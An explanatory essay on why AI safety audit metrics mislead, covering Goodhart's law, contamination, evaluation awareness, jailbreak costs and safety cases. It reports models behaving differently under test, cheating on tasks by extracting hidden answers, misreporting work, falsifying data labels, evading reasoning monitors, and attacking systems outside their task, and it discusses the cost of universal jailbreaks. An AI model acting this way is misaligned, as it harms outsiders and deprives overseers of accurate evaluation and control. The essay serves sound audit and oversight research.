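| Redactions | The wording of the test items and jailbreaks |
| Developer's reply | The developer disputes the fail because few customers know these jailbreaks |
| Auditor's response | The policy names this set of jailbreaks and has no exemption for rare attacks, so the finding stands |
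| Valid until | Any change to the model, filters or standing instructions, and no later than 14 November |

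## What happens when developers or models optimise for the metric

The auditor of the invented chat app recommended a jailbreak test with new items. The developer can find the old items in its logs, so it could block those and change nothing else. The app's score would then improve, but the app would be about as easy to jailbreak as before.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem when writing about British monetary policy. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits Strathern in 1997 with the better-known version, that a measure of success stops being a good measure once it becomes the target. Goodhart's law concerns measures that were informative until someone optimised for them, rather than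 measures that were poor proxies from the start.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms it. The paper proves that which form occurs depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. The strong form is more likely when very large gaps are rare but not negligible.

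*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that often occur together. It begins with someone who accepts whatever scores above a fixed threshold, as an auditor does.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of luck on the best scores. If a score is a system's true quality plus random error, the best scores tend to come from systems with favourable errors, so their true quality is on average lower than their scores indicate. This happens with any inexact metric. For example, if an app has the lowest answer rate of ten apps, at 3.8 per cent, its true rate is probably higher.

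Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes systems outside the range in which the metric was informative. Among systems that answer between 5 and 20 per cent of harmful requests, a lower rate may well mean that a system judges requests better, but the rates closest to zero may come from systems that refuse every question about chemistry.

In causal Goodhart, an intervention, even a well-meant one, breaks the link between the metric and the goal. Suppose an auditor gives the developer a list of the 70 prohibited requests its app answered, and the engineers block each one. The app now answers none of the prohibited requests in that test, but it still answers about 7 per cent of others.

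Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose aims differ from those of the person relying on the metric. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* gives the example of colonial Hanoi, where officials paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. A developer would do something similar if it applied a stricter filter to the auditor's account than to its customers' accounts.

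### Real improvement, narrow improvement and manipulation

If an app's answer rate on the auditor's list falls from 7 to 3 per cent, the auditor needs to know why. Two further tests can help, one with new requests from the auditor's account and one with new requests from ordinary customer accounts.

| Explanation | Old list | New requests, auditor's account | New requests, ordinary accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
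| The app is safer | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| The app has improved only on the test items | 3% | 7% | 7% |
| The app treats the auditor differently | 3% | 3% | 7% |

Narrow improvement is improvement on the test items alone, and it can happen by accident. Manipulation is a deliberate attempt to make the score overstate how well the system performs. The clearest example is giving the auditor special treatment, but a developer might also train on the test items on purpose. This would produce the same scores as training on them by accident, so an auditor cannot establish intent from the scores alone.

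### Training on test items

A test is contaminated when its items, or their answers, are in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified, the programming test that OpenAI abandoned in February 2026, consists of 500 tasks from public code repositories, which many developers also use for training. OpenAI first noticed a problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One hidden check required a parameter that the task description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release history.

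OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original solution, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. In one case Gemini needed only the task's ID. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so a separate model checked that it had not revealed too much. This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it does not show how much that raised their scores.

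The benchmark's faults increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. OpenAI found that 82 of the 138 tasks it audited (59.4 per cent) were extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6 per cent on the full 500-task benchmark, and the best published score was already 80.9 per cent. A score of 95 per cent would therefore have suggested contamination more than skill.

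Public lists of harmful requests can get into training data in the same way. Suppose an app answers 7 per cent of requests it has never seen, but has learned to refuse any that were in its training data. If about 460 of the auditor's 1,000 requests were in that data, the app would answer about 38 of the other 540, few enough to pass even under the strict rule that requires proof of compliance.

### Choosing the best of many versions

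A developer usually trains several versions of a model and releases the one that scores best in its tests. This is sensible, but the winning score is a biased estimate of how good that version is.

Suppose ten versions all have a true answer rate of 6 per cent, and the developer tests each on 1,000 requests. Chance gives the scores a standard deviation of about 0.75 percentage points. The lowest of the ten scores is on average about 4.8 per cent, which is 1.54 standard deviations below the true rate. Each version has a 10 per cent chance of meeting a 5 per cent limit on the bare score, and the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent, even though no version is safer than the others.

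In practice the versions' true rates would differ. If they vary around 6 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best score will average about 4.6 per cent, and the version with that score will have a true rate averaging about 5.6 per cent. Choosing the version with the best score therefore lowers the score by about 1.4 points but the true rate by only about 0.4.

A stricter decision rule helps. If a version can pass only with 38 or fewer non-compliant answers, the chance that at least one of ten identical versions with a true non-compliance rate of 6 per cent will pass is only about 1 per cent. For ten versions just over the 5 per cent limit, the chance is still about 36 per cent. It works better if the developer chooses a version using its own tests and the auditor then tests that version once on new items.

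### Special prompts and extra refusals

Instructions can also improve a score, as an instruction to be honest did for one small model on MASK. The improvement is real if the developer keeps that instruction in the product, but if the developer adds it only for the test, the score describes a system that nobody can use. The auditor should compare the instructions in the tested system with those in the released one.

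Limiting how often a system may refuse legitimate requests makes it harder for a developer to reduce answers to requests it should refuse by making it refuse more of everything. But a developer that knows both lists of test requests can train the system to refuse one and answer the other, so the legitimate requests also have to be new to the developer.

### Stopping just inside the limit

A pass mark gives a developer little reason to do better than pass. If the limit is 5 per cent, a team that has cut its model's answer rate to 4.9 per cent can move on to other work. The results can then look manipulated even though they aren't.

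The government wanted English ambulance services to reach 75 per cent of possibly life-threatening calls within eight minutes by 2001. In 2000–01, 3 of 32 services met the target. From 2002, the government published star ratings that named failing services and put their chief executives' jobs at risk. In 2004–05, 26 of 31 services met the target (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009, *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*).

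Some of the improvement was false. Health inspectors found that staff in about a third of services had "corrected" response times by hand. In one service, the number of recorded responses spiked sharply at eight minutes. To test such jumps, the inspectors used the trend between seven and eight minutes to predict how many responses would take between eight and nine. In most of the services where they judged the jump significant, the actual number was outside the 95 per cent prediction interval.

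But the inspectors estimated that corrections to the records had raised a service's reported performance by at most 6 per cent, while performance had improved by up to 20 per cent since 1999. Wales had the same target without star ratings, and its ambulance service never met it. Attaching consequences to the target seems to have produced real improvements as well as false records, which is a reason to police a limit instead of abandoning it.

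Other distortions were harder to measure. The share of emergency calls classed as life-threatening varied fivefold between services. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues reclassified calls to meet the target, but inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. Some services allegedly moved ambulances from rural areas to towns, where they could reach more people in time.

The eight-minute threshold also had no special medical significance. In a study of cardiac arrests in Scotland, 6 per cent of patients survived to leave hospital, and the researchers estimated that responses in eight or five minutes would have raised this to between 8 and 10 per cent. England's current standard for the most urgent calls is an average of 7 minutes, with 90 per cent of responses inside 15, according to the Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times*. An average improves with every minute saved.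 An AI audit can similarly recognise differences among developers that pass by publishing their exact scores, so that a developer at 2 per cent looks better than one at 4.9.

The inspectors had thousands of ambulance response times to analyse, while an AI developer may publish only a few scores a year. Grok 4.1's dishonesty rate of 49 per cent, against a limit of 50, therefore does not by itself prove gaming. A cluster of scores just inside the limit across many releases would be more suspicious, but it could still have an innocent cause. For example, one ambulance service's response times had spikes at every minute because staff had rounded many of them.

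### Systems that behave differently under test

In 2006, Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, managers and engineers concluded that they could not meet the limits and still attract enough customers, so they decided to cheat the official laboratory test. The cars' software detected the test and turned the emission controls fully on, then reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States.

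Volkswagen's software could recognise the emissions test because regulators had published the exact driving pattern. The cars would have passed every time the same laboratory test was repeated. West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road, but Volkswagen employees continued to mislead regulators for more than 18 months. The company paid $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties in one settlement alone, and had to begin road tests with portable equipment. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records that the agency announced its own screening for such software in September 2015.

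An AI model may recognise that it is being tested without anyone having programmed it to, which is called evaluation awareness. In one set of tests for sabotage of AI research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5 per cent of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 36.3 per cent with it. The figures for a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 were 12.7 and 17.1 per cent. These rates include only what the models wrote, but when testers asked, both models could tell the tests from real use. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than the company's earlier models.

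A model's recognition of tests matters to an audit only if it changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model recognises 30 per cent of the auditor's requests as a test and refuses all of those, but answers 7 per cent of the rest. It answers 4.9 per cent of the auditor's requests overall and passes a 5 per cent limit on the raw score, although it answers 7 per cent of such requests from ordinary users.

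The evidence that models behave this way is mixed. According to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025), the testing organisation Apollo Research could not rule out that Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates were partly due to its awareness of being tested. Apollo also doubted that it could learn much about Claude Opus 4.6's alignment without substantial further experiments. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's description of an experiment in which researchers suppressed one of Opus 4.6's internal signals for recognising a test. The model's misaligned behaviour increased moderately but remained less common than in Sonnet 4.5.

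Other findings are more reassuring. Anthropic saw only modest effects on behaviour in Claude Opus 4.8, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues which found that reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. Models can also guess wrong. Forkast reports that in one Apollo test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out what the test was measuring and was completely mistaken in about 70 per cent of those samples.

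An auditor shouldn't discard a result just because the model mentioned being tested, but a clean score is weaker evidence if the model often does this. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Auditors can also choose tests that are harder to recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how detectable each benchmark is and how good each model is at detecting benchmarks.

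### When the model cheats

A model can also exploit faults in a test without its developer telling it to. METR (2026) encountered this when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

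The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the test's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting a cheat as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly. Discarding the cheats left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. If a safety framework required extra safeguards above 40 hours, the model would have been below the threshold under METR's standard method and above it under the other two. The decision rule therefore has to specify, before the test begins, how to score cheating.

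Scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend in AI abilities led METR to believe that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, and METR warned readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

METR was also somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse problems. If a later model cheated less, it might have become more honest or better at hiding its cheating. METR thinks ordinary pre-release testing cannot determine which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

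### Countermeasures and their limits

| Countermeasure | What it addresses | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test, with items the developer has never seen | Training on known items | Experts must write the items and keep them secret | Models that recognise tests in general |
| Rotating test, with new items each time | Gradual leaks | A new set for every audit | Real changes, if the new set is easier or harder |
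| Unannounced sampling of the released system | Special treatment of the auditor | Ordinary accounts and permission to use them | Anything that happens before release |
| Access to training records | Contamination and selection among versions | Staff time and the risk of leaking trade secrets | Reworded items and missing records |
| Penalties for test-specific changes | The incentive to manipulate | Disputes over which changes count | Changes that nobody discovers |

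A held-out test is most useful when compared with a public one. If an app answers 30 of 1,000 public requests and 35 of 500 held-out ones, its rates are 3 and 7 per cent, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If it answers 40 public requests and 25 held-out ones, the rates are 4 and 5 per cent, and chance could easily explain the gap. A held-out test of this size can therefore reveal heavy contamination but not a small advantage. The two sets also have to be equally difficult, or auditors could blame the developer for a gap caused by the test writer's choices.

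Private test items are expensive to write, as OpenAI acknowledges about its GDPval benchmark, whose tasks come from specialists in each field. Private items also become less valuable with each use, because the developer could keep copies once the auditor sends them through the developer's servers. Test writers can add a marker, called a canary string, that lets developers filter the items out of their training data. The filter works only if the marker stays with the items and the developer looks for it.

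Rotating test items limits the damage from leaks but makes one year's score harder to compare with the next. An auditor can include some old items with the new ones to check whether the difficulty has changed, although the old items may have leaked by then.

Unannounced sampling is the closest equivalent to the road tests of Volkswagen's cars. An auditor might send the same 200 requests from an account known to be the auditor's and from ordinary accounts. Suppose eight requests get an answer only on the ordinary accounts, and none gets an answer only on the auditor's. If the developer treated both kinds of account alike, each mismatch would be equally likely to go either way, and all eight would go the same way in only about one in 128 such comparisons. The check is inexpensive, but it would miss a model that changes its behaviour in response to test-like wording, because the wording is the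 same on every account.

Training records can reveal problems that scores cannot. The auditor can search the training data for test items and count how many versions the developer tried. But exact searches miss translated or reworded items, and the developer decides what to record. An incomplete record should lower the audit's assurance level.

Penalties for gaming a test need a narrow definition of gaming, because audits are meant to make developers improve their filters after failing. A workable rule would forbid deliberate training on items the developer knows are in the test and any change that takes effect only during testing. Penalties also depend on detection. Volkswagen cheated for years although the law already prohibited it. In England, auditors found that Wiltshire's ambulance service had altered nearly 600 response times for its most urgent calls between April 2005 and July 2006,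 up to three years after inspectors had identified it as one of the worst offenders.

For most audits, new items and a check from ordinary accounts seem the best place to start, because together they can distinguish between the three explanations for a better score. Searching training records is worth the extra effort when the stakes are high or the results on public and held-out items differ.

### Publishing the metric but not the items

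American regulators had to publish the emissions limit so that carmakers could design for it. Volkswagen's software exploited the test procedure, which was also public and never varied. An AI auditor could publish the definition of the metric, the grading rules, the threshold and the decision rule, but keep the test items secret.

Developers can reasonably object that they need to know what they are aiming for and that the grading rules will leave some cases unclear. For example, a question about how much pesticide would poison a dog could come from a worried owner or a malicious neighbour. The auditor can publish a few dozen retired test items, each with the correct grade and the reason for it. If the auditor never reuses these items, a developer gains nothing by memorising them.

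Keeping the items secret makes it harder for the public to check the test. OpenAI and other reviewers found the broken tasks in the two SWE-bench tests because they could read the tasks. Without that access, a developer could pass or fail a faulty test for years before anyone outside noticed the fault. Independent reviewers could check the items under a promise of confidentiality, and the auditor could publish each set after retiring it. Before the test, the auditor could also publish a digital fingerprint of the items, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed one.

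It seems better to keep most tests secret until they are retired. A public test is easier to check, but developers may soon be able to pass it without making their systems safer. Some requests about pathogens would be too dangerous to publish even after the test is retired, so the public would have to rely on reviewers to check those. The developer should have no part in choosing these reviewers.

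## When a passing score does not show low risk

Suppose nobody has gamed the test. The invented chat app answers 31 of 1,000 prohibited requests that its developer has never seen, which is within its 5 per cent limit, and it treats ordinary accounts the same way as the auditor's. The app could still be dangerous, because the answer rate may be a poor guide to the harm people worry about.

Psychologists faced this problem when testing traits such as personality, which nobody can check directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a metric measures what its users say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes several ways to check it. The test items should cover every important part of the property, and the scores should predict what happens outside the test. The scores should also agree with those from other tests of the same property, but not with those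 from tests of something else.

Getting from "the app passed" to "the app is low-risk" takes four premises:

1. The test items resemble what people really ask the app to do.
2. The behaviour that the test counts is what causes the harm.
3. An average over all the items reflects rare but severe failures.
4. The app behaves in use as it did in the test.

If any of these is false, the pass can be perfectly accurate and the risk still high.

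### Do the items resemble real use?

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. At least 27 per cent of the benchmarks took some of their items from whatever data were easy to get, and 17.1 per cent sampled any at random from a defined set. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks. Convenient items can make a score misleading. For example, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a model's good score on its questions does not predict how the model will handle larger numbers.

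Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures contain some measurement error, because experts who coded the same papers for the review agreed only moderately. Most of the benchmarks measure ability rather than safety, but safety benchmarks have the added difficulty that they often target properties, such as "harmlessness", with no agreed definition.

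xAI's first model card is a good example of what unrepresentative items can hide. It reported that Grok 4 answered 0 or 1 per cent of harmful requests, even under attack. After the card came out, the model still complied with a plain request for detailed instructions for making sarin, a nerve agent, according to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. (It soon stopped doing so.) AI Lab Watch guessed that xAI's test requests might all have stated an intention to do harm. One reply can't establish an answer rate, but a would-be poisoner has no reason to announce the plan, so a test made up of such announcements would miss the requests that matter most.

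Test items can also be harder than real use, in which case a bad score may exaggerate the risk. OpenAI builds many of its safety tests from conversations that its earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent normal traffic.

### Does lying on MASK lead to serious harm?

xAI's limit on dishonesty rested on the idea that a lying model is harder to control. There is a reasonable case for this. People supervise AI agents largely by reading what the agents report about their own work, and that is no use if the reports are false. A more knowledgeable model is not necessarily a more honest one, either.

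There is also evidence that MASK measures lying. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, Ren and colleagues asked it a follow-up question designed to remove the pressure. Its account of whether it had lied matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6 per cent of the clear cases. Across 27 models, factual accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60), which would not happen if MASK were only testing knowledge.

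AI Lab Watch accepts that MASK measures something but objects that it "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". In one of the test's scenarios, the model is a marketing assistant for San Diego Zoo and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. A model that says yes puts a sales pitch ahead of the truth. The catastrophic case is a model with aims of its own that behaves well until people trust it, and such a model would have every reason to answer the tourist honestly. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists MASK's six types of prompt, which include requests to invent statistics, continue a false draft and stand by an earlier lie, but none of the six gives the model a secret aim to protect.

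The objection seems right about passes. Grok 4.5's low dishonesty rate of 0.67 per cent is good for tourists, but it is hardly evidence that the model has no hidden aims. The objection is weaker for failures. A model that lies on 72 per cent of the questions will help a dishonest business mislead its customers, which is harmful even if it isn't catastrophic.

xAI's limit was also lax on its own terms. MASK does not count evasions as lies, so a model could lie on 49 per cent of the questions, dodge all the others, never once tell the truth under pressure, and pass.

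Other tests address concerns about supervision more directly. OpenAI measures how often its models misreport their coding work, for instance by claiming to have run a check that they skipped, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol did this four times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. Apollo did not treat Astra's low rate as substantial evidence of good alignment, partly because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

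### Safety scores that follow general ability

A safety benchmark can also measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Safetywashing* by collecting the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They combined each model's scores into one capability score, weighting the benchmarks to capture the most variation between models, and then calculated how strongly scores on each safety benchmark correlated with it.

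Scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed models' general capability. MT-Bench, which developers used to test alignment with human preferences, correlated 78.7 per cent with capability. Ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another by 67.5 per cent on average, so by this measure MT-Bench was a fairly typical capability test. The models tested are now old and the figures may have changed, but anyone can repeat the method on current models.

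If scores on a safety benchmark rise with general capability, a developer could meet the minimum just by training a bigger model. That model may make fewer careless mistakes, but it may also give better help to someone planning an attack. A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, because a benchmark that assigned scores at random would also have a correlation near zero.

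### One success is enough for an attacker

An attacker who gets a refusal can try again, so an answer rate of 1 in 20 does not show low risk. If every attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 14 attempts succeeds is 1 minus 0.95 to the power 14, or 51 per cent. A limit of 1 in 200 only raises the number of attempts needed for even odds to 139.

Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance can be much lower or much higher. Each system in this table scores 5 per cent on an audit.

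| How the failures arise | Chance of at least one answer in 14 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every attempt has the same 5% chance | 51% |
| 1 in 20 requests always gets an answer, and the rest never do | 5% |
| 1 in 10 requests gets an answer half the time, and the rest never do | 10% |
| 1 of 20 jailbreaks always works, and the rest never do | 70% |

In the first three rows, the attacker repeats one request. In the last row, the attacker tries 14 different jailbreaks, finds the one that works, and can then use it to get an answer to every request on the list. AI Lab Watch made this point about xAI's limit of 1 in 20, arguing that it makes no difference if a system resists most jailbreaks when a user can easily find one that always works.

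The answer rate also doesn't account for attackers learning from each refusal and improving their later attempts. Nor does it reflect the effect of monitoring, since a developer that watches for repeated attempts can close the account after the fifth.

A better metric counts a system as safe only if it withstands all of a fixed number of attempts. OpenAI's card for Astra includes a test of this kind by the security company Gray Swan, which hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read. Within 15 attempts per scenario, at least one attack succeeded an estimated 8.5 per cent of the time against Astra and 27 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own test of the same type of attack averaged over single attempts, and Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of them. The two tests used different attacks, so repetition does not explain the whole gap, but a reader who saw only the 99.79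 per cent figure would think the problem was nearly solved.

An average also gives every failure the same weight. If 30 of the chat app's 31 answers were about shoplifting and one was a usable recipe for a pathogen, the recipe would matter more than the other 30 combined. The audit should grade failures by severity and set a separate, much lower limit for the most severe.

### What it costs to defeat the safeguards

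FAR.AI has measured safeguards by how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat them. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reports tests of four leading models under identical conditions. FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable attacks that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking. Its software combined known techniques automatically, and the researchers estimated what it would cost an attacker with the same software to find a working universal jailbreak.

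| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all the fields tested; $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; over $14,000 |

Two weeks earlier, xAI had reported refusal rates for Grok 4.5 on dangerous biology and chemistry queries that would have met its old limit of 1 in 20 answered. If FAR.AI tested the same safeguards, its results show that a system can meet that limit and still be cheap to break.

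The dollar figures are rough. They assume a low-effort attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and for some models an expert could find ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, so the two strongest models may have weaknesses it did not look for. But the gap between the weakest and strongest models is more than 200-fold, which is too large to attribute to rough estimates.

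Measuring the effort needed to get past safeguards also shows progress that a yes-or-no test would miss. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

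A developer could turn this into a threshold by promising, for example, that an outside team with a $20,000 budget will find no universal jailbreak. That promise would still cover only the developer's own system. An attacker who fails to jailbreak one model can try another, so public safety depends heavily on which available capable model has the weakest safeguards.

### Harm that no answer rate covers

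In July 2026, AI agents escaped one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI now distinguishes two ways a model with Astra's hacking skills could lead to severe harm. Malicious people may use the model, or the model may take unauthorised actions itself. An answer rate covers only the first, so even a perfect answer rate would not have warned of the break-in.

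The incident shows that agents can harm outsiders before release, so a safety promise limited to public products does not cover this risk. It doesn't establish that OpenAI's products attack strangers in ordinary use, because the agents were working on exceptionally hard hacking problems and one incident is not enough to estimate a rate.

AISI had its own incident while running seven models through 122 cyber tests. It had given the agents live internet access but, as OpenAI notes, no explicit rules for using it. AISI later built a simulated test from real cases like these. The model gets a difficult hacking challenge on a system where internet access seems to have been left on by accident, and AISI records whether the model attacks targets outside the challenge. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people rely on) in 29.2 per cent of runs,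 compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

Two of OpenAI's tests had put the same two models in the opposite order.

| Test of staying within the task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a tempting planted target (OpenAI) | 55.4% | 0% |
| Serious misbehaviour on replayed coding tasks (OpenAI) | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Completes an out-of-scope supply chain attack (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

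Tests of the same property should agree, so these tests probably measure different things. If OpenAI had published a 1 per cent limit on the planted-target test, Astra would have passed with a perfect score of zero. OpenAI claimed little for this result, noting that the test covers two planted services in one unusual kind of task.

AISI's 29.2 per cent does not mean that Astra attacks somebody in 29 per cent of its tasks, or that the released product would behave this way. AISI had switched off the classifiers designed to block such attacks, and Astra could not reach any real system. The model also sometimes noticed flaws in the simulation, so it may have known that nothing was at stake. The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal as well. OpenAI's card gives an earlier result from AISI's evaluation in which Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 once the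 instructions more explicitly ruled out the internet.

The result implies that Astra's own judgement is not a sufficient safeguard. The classifiers, monitoring and isolation of the system have to work, and a report on the released product should include tests of each.

A test can be easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. In December, AISI reported that Astra and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats. The network had no security staff to respond, one important Windows defence was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. These conditions made the attack easier. But a human helper or a bigger budget could have made the models more effective, so an auditor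 can't simply discount the result by a standard amount.

### Why a failed minimum still tells an auditor something

These objections weaken the case for passing scores more than the case for thresholds, because a failure can be stronger evidence than a pass. Suppose that 40 of 100 systems have weak safeguards, and that a mediocre test fails half of the weak systems and 2 per cent of the strong ones. About 21 systems fail, and 20 of them are weak, so a failure raises the chance that a system is weak from 40 to 94 per cent. Of the 79 that pass, 20 are weak, so a pass lowers the chance only to 25 per cent. A regulator would be right to act on a failure here, but not to relax after a pass.

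FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which it published with the leaderboard, requires a model to withstand attacks that other developers already defend against in their own products. FAR.AI does not regard a model that meets the standard as secure, but a developer whose model falls short can't use the excuse that the problem is unsolved.

The argument works only if safe systems rarely fail. If a test is full of extremely hard items, or counts harmless behaviour as a failure, a failed item may be very weak evidence that the system is unsafe.

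Imperfect metrics can also be used to compare models. FAR.AI notes that developers have usually compared a new model with their previous one, which can show improvement but not whether the safeguards work well. Running the same attacks on four companies' models revealed a difference that none of the companies' own reports would have shown. Small differences are less reliable, because a flaw in the test may affect one model more than another.

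AI Lab Watch argues that no test of behaviour before release can produce strong evidence that a model lacks hidden aims. It prefers limiting the damage a misaligned model could do and watching for signs of trouble. For misalignment, I think a numerical limit on a benchmark like MASK is worth having only as a minor supplement to these measures.

### Checking a metric against real events

The most direct way to validate a metric is to check whether it would have given warning of past incidents. OpenAI created its planted-target test after the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which predates the break-in, attacked the planted targets more than half the time, so the test would probably have given warning if it had existed in June. AISI also found past incidents valuable for designing tests, but cautioned that evaluators have to spot new kinds of failure too, which it called an urgent and open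 problem.

A developer can also check whether its test scores predict what happens after release. Suppose the last four versions of the chat app had answer rates of 9, 7, 5 and 3 per cent in testing, and reviewers then found 41, 33, 22 and 14 harmful answers in equal samples of real conversations. The test seems to track real behaviour. If the reviewers had instead found 24, 19, 26 and 22, the answer rate would have fallen by two-thirds without a similar fall in harmful answers after release, and the developer would need a new test. This method does not work for mass-casualty weapons, because there will hopefully never be enough incidents to count.

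Realistic trials can supply some of the evidence earlier. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had previously given to AI agents and had Astra redo the last step of each, with another model simulating the tools. A monitor then graded any misbehaviour by severity. It flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, such as using a secret credential without permission, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra's rate of 0.063 per cent is very low, but at that rate a million such tasks would produce about 630 serious flags.

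OpenAI also tested how realistic the simulated runs were. A judging model shown pairs of real and simulated runs mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time. The simulation was therefore fairly convincing, since a judge that could not tell them apart would be wrong 50 per cent of the time. However, the tasks came from OpenAI's own engineers, and the company warns against treating the result as a direct measure of safety among outside customers.

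### Safety cases

No single score can support all four premises, so a developer that wants to show low risk has to combine several kinds of evidence. One way is a safety case, which AISI describes as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a specific setting, in training or in use. The developer breaks the overall claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each and states what would prove it wrong.

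Suppose the invented developer has repaired its coding agent and wants to convince a bank that the agent is safe to use.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely carries out malicious requests | It carried out 4 of 200 malicious tasks, which proves compliance with the 5% limit | Real requests that look nothing like the test items |
| Defeating its safeguards is expensive | An outside team spent $20,000 without finding a universal jailbreak | A cheaper attack that becomes public next month |
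| It stays within its assigned task | Tests with tempting shortcuts, and replays of past tasks | An incident of a kind that no test covered |
| If it misbehaves, the damage is small | Inspection of its isolation from other systems, and drills that time how fast staff can stop it | An escape, or misbehaviour that the monitors miss |

The published metric supports only the claim about malicious requests. A bank that saw only this metric would know little about the other three claims, and the bank's biggest worry may well be the agent's own unauthorised actions.

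Evidence in a safety case can also weaken over time. OpenAI treats monitoring as an extra layer of protection for Astra, and its monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning. But OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than that of the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors when testers instruct it to. A safety case for Astra that reused the monitoring evidence from GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore overstate the protection.

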